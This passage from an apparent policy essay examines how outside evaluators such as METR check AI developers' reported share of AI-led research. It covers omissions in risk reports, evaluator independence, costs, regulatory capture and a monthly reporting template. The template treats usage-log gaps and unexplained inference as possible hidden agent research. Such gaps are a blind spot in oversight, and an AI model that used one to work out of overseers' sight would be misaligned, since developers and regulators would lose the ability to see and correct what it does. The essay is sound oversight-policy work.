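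Redaction rules also don't cover material that the developer never put in the document. METR found no redactions to comment on when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR did not examine whether leaving them out was appropriate. The gap between the public and private versions of the August report, which Brinsa treats as more important than the speed-up itself, was also an omission rather than a redaction. A developer should be allowed to withhold evidence, but both versions should state the same conclusion with the same confidence.

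Congress could also demand the full text. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena overrides a company's wish for secrecy and doesn't need a new statute. But it requires a committee majority that wants the answer, takes time to enforce if the company resists, and shows the share at only one point in time, though the share changes every month. Committees can publish what they obtain, so the worry about rivals would return. Few committees have staff who could regrade a sample of tasks.

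*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the most radical answer, which is to remove the rivalry. Under a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China would regulate advanced AI jointly. Roughly anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code, everyone could see, and anyone could run the same experiments. Outsiders could then calculate the share themselves instead of trusting a reported one. But the plan requires an arms control agreement that the two governments have not made, so it won't help anyone checking a reported share next year.

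### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

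METR's conduct since then is some evidence against the charge of closeness. Two months after Gyges wrote, METR published the finding that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed a threshold that the company had publicly said it had not reached. In May, METR had already concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. An evaluator that wanted to please the company would have avoided both statements. But social ties can also affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and published criticism doesn't rule that out.

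Embedded evaluators have less authority than the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei has compared them. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order the bank to change what it does. Anthropic invited METR, sets the terms of access and keeps the power to redact. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody mentions it.

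Money can create the same pressure. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it. METR is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, but it accepts free access and tokens from the companies. Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. A consultancy in that position may evaluate security practices competently, but it is a poor choice to decide whether its partner has to stop work.

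Checking costs little by the industry's standards. METR's assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over half a person-year. At an assumed and generous $500,000 per person-year, the labour cost about $265,000. Four such checks a year at each of five developers would cost about $5.3 million. If every check also used $400,000 of AI models, as METR's Hugging Face investigation did, the total would be roughly $13 million, less than a sixth of the budget IFP wants for CAISI. Free tokens could therefore be worth more than the evaluators' time.

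Donors could easily cover the cost, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Qualified people are scarcer than money, because anyone who can read an agent's transcript and tell who led the work could earn more at the company under review. It would be better if developers paid a compulsory fee to a public body that chose the evaluators, moved them between companies and guaranteed their access by law. US national banks already fund their supervisors through such fees. Staff could still move between evaluators and developers, so the public body would need to require a waiting period between the two jobs.

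### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry, or its largest companies, controls the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Leading companies can benefit from rules that make it expensive or illegal for others to catch up. They also have the lawyers to write those rules and the data that regulators would rely on.

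The usual reply to concerns about the competitive burden of reporting is that the duty falls on the leading companies. SB 53's main requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company of that size could spend $2 million a year measuring its share, or 0.4 percent of revenue, while a start-up would spend nothing. Reporting also doesn't stop any company from training models. IFP's criteria for near-term policy address the same concern by ruling out measures that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

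This reply is convincing for reporting but much less so for the power to block training, which could lock in the current ranking of companies even if a government used it honestly. Legislators can require reporting without creating that power.

Capture could also happen less visibly, through the definition of the share. Anthropic's method is the most complete available, so a regulator in a hurry might copy it. Every developer's share would then depend on a task basket based on Anthropic's work, and perhaps on a judge that Anthropic built. A standards body that includes outside researchers should set the definition, test it on records from several companies, and publish the grading rules.

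### A reporting template

A checker could ask for the following fields every month. The last column gives the widest audience that should see each field. "Regulator" includes any evaluator the regulator appoints.

| Field | What the developer enters | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | The rules in force, the date the developer fixed them, and the share under both old and new rules if anything changed | Public |
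| 2. Hours by level | Human-equivalent hours from AL0 to AL5 on the fixed task basket, with coding, analysis and decisions shown separately | Public |
| 3. Volume | The number of tasks at each level, including work outside the basket, and the hours people spent checking | Public |
| 4. Error | Sampling margin, results of blind regrading, and how often graders moved tasks up and down across the AL4 border | Public |
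| 5. Gaps | The fraction of billed tokens missing from the usage logs, and how the developer graded unrecorded work | Public |
| 6. Compute | Chip-hours by use, adding up to the invoiced total, with unexplained inference on its own line | Regulator |
| 7. Major decisions | Large training runs approved, and how often AI supplied the options or the recommendation that people adopted | Regulator |
| 8. Other figures | Every other AI share given to investors, officials or the press for the same period, with its definition | Public |
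| 9. Redactions | What kind of material is missing, why, who holds the full text, and the evaluator's estimate with and without it | Public |
| 10. Responsibility | The officer who signed, the evaluator, who paid, which requests the developer refused, and how staff can object in confidence | Public |

The developer should have to fill in every field. Where it gives no figure, it should enter "not measured" or "refused", with a reason, because the two answers call for different responses. A company that has never measured the hours its staff spend checking agents' work can start next month. If a company has compute accounts but won't show them to the regulator, the checker has a reason to count its unexplained inference as research by agents.
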